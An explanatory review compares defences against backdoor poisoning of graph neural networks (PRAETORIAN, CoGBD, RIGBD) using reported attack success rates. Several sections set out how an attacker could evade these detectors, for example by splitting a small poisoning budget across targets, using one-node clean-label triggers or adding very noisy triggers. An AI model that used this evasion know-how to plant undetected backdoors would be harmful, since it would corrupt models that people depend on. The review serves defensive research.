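In the multi-target test, separate backdoors had different target labels. PRAETORIAN reduced DPGBA's ASR from 90.4 to 0.0 per cent and UGBA's from 96.0 to 2.2 per cent. Precision and recall were above 92 per cent for both victims and trigger nodes, and clean accuracy rose from 81.8 to 82.9 per cent. This is direct evidence, still missing for trigger reconstruction, that a defence on graphs can handle several targets at once.

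The description of the test omits the dataset and the number of targets. Clean accuracy was too high for Flickr or OGB-arxiv, where models reach only about 45 and 65 per cent, which leaves Cora, with at most seven targets, or PubMed, with at most three. The description also omits the number of victims per target, although PRAETORIAN needs a minimum number to recognise each target.

Yang and colleagues argue that the same grouping would handle attacks in which each true class has its own target. This is plausible because PRAETORIAN does not require the mapping from true classes to targets, but they did not test it.

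### Splitting a small poisoning budget

The minimum of five nodes per label prevents a few high-scoring clean nodes from looking like another target. It also gives an attacker a way to hide. With one target on Cora, where the standard attack has only ten victims, Yang and colleagues varied this minimum and averaged the results over four attacks:

| Minimum nodes per label | Remaining ASR (%) | Recall for trigger nodes (%) |
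|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 80.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.40 | 92.4 |
| 10 | 22.43 | 81.7 |
| 11 | 46.19 | 50.0 |

When no group reaches the minimum, PRAETORIAN skips the repair and leaves the backdoor in place. On OGB-arxiv, where the attack has 565 victims, a minimum of 100 did not cause this failure.

Dividing the same budget over several targets should have a similar effect to raising the minimum. This is an inference, since the multi-target results do not include tests with different budgets. If an attacker divides $B$ victims equally among $k$ targets, each target has $B/k$ of them. Every group can reach five without help from wrongly flagged clean nodes only if

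$$B \ge 5k.$$

When ten victims are split evenly between two targets, each target has five, so missing one victim can hide a target. PRAETORIAN found 86 per cent of GTA's victims in the single-target tests on Cora. If it found each victim independently with that probability, it would find all five victims of a given target 47 per cent of the time, and all ten victims 22 per cent of the time.

For partial detection, an unequal split can be worse than an equal one. With seven victims for one target and three for another, the first group can pass while the second cannot. PRAETORIAN would apply its single-target rule and repair only the first backdoor. With three targets and groups of four, three and three, none would pass and PRAETORIAN would do nothing.

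A budget this small may also weaken the attack. None of the experiments shows that a backdoor can work with only three or four examples per target, and EUMC had about 14 per target on Cora.

The standard 40 victims on PubMed would give each of its three classes about 13, and 565 victims on OGB-arxiv would give each of its 40 classes about 14, so these larger budgets would leave each class well above the minimum of five. On Cora, a defender could lower the minimum to three, which worked as well as five in the single-target tests, but that would not help if an attacker could plant a backdoor with two victims.

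### Attacks designed to evade PRAETORIAN

A one-node clean-label attack weakens both scores. The attacker attaches a single node to each victim and chooses victims that already belong to the target class, so their labels stay correct. With only one node, the trigger has no internal pattern. Hiding it also changes the victim's prediction little, because the victim's other features and neighbours already indicate the same class.

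The most resistant version used DPGBA on Cora with ten victims. PRAETORIAN found only 28 per cent of the victims and reduced the ASR from 53.74 to 18.09 per cent. With 40 victims, it found about 60 per cent and reduced the ASR to 0.44 per cent. The attacker therefore faces a trade-off, because the hardest version to detect worked only about half the time without a defence.

Some of the remaining 18.09 per cent may not come from a planted backdoor, because DPGBA triggers also had some success against a clean GCN in the RIGBD experiments. Those experiments used larger triggers, so the figures are not directly comparable.

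Yang and colleagues did more damage with a noisier attack, which added random noise with a standard deviation 30 times that of the original features to triggers of up to 100 nodes. On Cora, some versions still had an ASR of at least 80 per cent after the defence. The attacker has to add many nodes, though, and the largest combination tested, with 100 trigger nodes for each of 160 victims, would add 16,000 to a dataset of 2,708. A simple check of the graph's size or the number of links per node might catch such an attack, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

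Knowing how PRAETORIAN works did not help an attacker who used small triggers. In one test, the attacker repeatedly ran the complete defence and selected the triggers that survived it best. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial detection, but the defender detected the third and used it to find the others. The attack success rate fell from 98.09 per cent to zero. Clean accuracy, already low at 71.56 per cent, fell to 68.07 per cent.

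### One-to-N and N-to-One triggers

Yang and colleagues did not test N-to-One attacks, or One-to-N attacks that choose a target through the trigger's value. PRAETORIAN's design suggests it would have more trouble with these One-to-N attacks, at least when the trigger is in the victim's own features, as in the 2023 poster. Its external score measures how the predictions for a node's neighbours change when that node's features are hidden. A trigger in the victim's features mainly affects the victim's own prediction, which the score leaves out.

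N-to-One triggers might be easier to find this way than by reconstruction. The earlier unit $\max(0,a+b+c-2)$ gives no signal to a search that starts without the trigger. But the poisoned graph contains all three parts, so hiding any one of them reduces the unit's output from 1 to 0 and can reverse the victim's prediction. If each part is a node linked directly to the victim, all three should have high external scores.

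The result could differ if only one trigger node is linked to the victim. Hiding a more distant node might also deactivate the backdoor, but the external score would miss this because it checks only immediate neighbours. Yang and colleagues analyse a theoretical trigger of this kind, in which all the nodes are needed and have the same features. The internal score can help here because the visible nodes reveal the hidden node's features. An attacker could make those features harder to infer by giving the trigger nodes unrelated features.

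This advantage also depends on the training data containing the complete trigger. In the multi-channel image attack described earlier, each poisoned image contained only one part of the trigger. If graph data were poisoned the same way, a search would find the parts separately, and the defender might not realise that the attacker intended to combine them.

### Triggers held in node features

Pan and colleagues address triggers written into a victim's features in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, also from May 2026. Their method, CoGBD, looks for nodes whose features do not fit those of their neighbours. They call this fit feature-based homophily:

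$$H(v)=\mathrm{sim}\big(x_v,\;\text{combined features of } v\text{'s neighbours}\big).$$

In a citation network, for example, a paper on databases would usually share many words with the papers it cites. Changing some of its features to words from another field would make it less similar to them.

For SPEAR, the feature-only attack that RIGBD misses, the average similarity on OGB-arxiv was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for victims. On Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, so this measure could hardly separate victims from clean nodes. The measured gaps are better evidence than Pan and colleagues' proof that effective attacks lower the similarity, because the proof assumes that moving a node towards the target class generally moves it away from its neighbours.

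CoGBD therefore trains a model to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbours, which gives two reconstruction errors per node. A third error measures how far the reconstructed neighbourhood is from the node's own features. A node's score is a weighted sum of the three errors. The defender flags the 3 per cent of nodes with the highest scores and cuts the links of flagged nodes that have no labels. The defender then trains a new model to be less confident in the recorded labels of the other flagged nodes.

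Most of the flagged nodes can be clean. The training part of OGB-arxiv has about 135,000 nodes, so flagging 3 per cent selects roughly 4,060, while the attack had 565 victims. For a feature-only attack, at least six out of seven flagged nodes would be clean even if CoGBD found every victim. CoGBD limits the harm by giving nodes different weights during training. Without these weights, clean accuracy under SPEAR fell from 67.2 to 63.9 per cent. The printed formula for the weights has the opposite sign from the paper's explanation, and would suppress the most suspicious nodes least.

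The table shows ASRs for SPEAR, in per cent.

| Dataset | No defence | RIGBD | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3 | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| PubMed | 92.8 | 90.0 | 7.3 |
| Flickr | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6 | 96.6 | 0.0 |

CoGBD also reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to less than 3 per cent on all four datasets, so it is the better-supported choice if the trigger might be in node features. For attacks with several targets, the evidence for PRAETORIAN is more direct.

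CoGBD does not group nodes by label, and its repair uses each flagged node's own recorded label. Splitting a small budget over several targets would therefore not run into a minimum like PRAETORIAN's. But CoGBD's threat model has only one target label. With a One-to-N feature trigger, values close to normal might produce smaller errors than extreme ones, so the top 3 per cent by error could still include one target's victims and leave out another's.

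Because CoGBD flags a fixed percentage of nodes, it also flags some in every graph, poisoned or not. It can repair a model while losing less than one point of accuracy on clean graphs on all four datasets, but its flags are not evidence of an attack. PRAETORIAN is more useful for diagnosis because it doesn't have to flag any nodes.

### The need for the poisoned data

Unlike GCleaner, all of these methods require the backdoored model's training data. RIGBD, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD also train a new model instead of repairing the existing one, so the defender must be able to do so.

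Computing time is a smaller obstacle. PRAETORIAN took about 26 minutes to score OGB-arxiv because it hides one node at a time and reruns the classifier each time. Yang and colleagues cut detection time to 5 per cent of the original by recalculating only the affected part of the graph and skipping nodes too far from the labelled ones.

Some attacks, such as Chen and colleagues' neighbouring backdoors, leave nothing to find in the data. Asking a supplier for the training data may not help either, because a dishonest one could hand over a clean copy.
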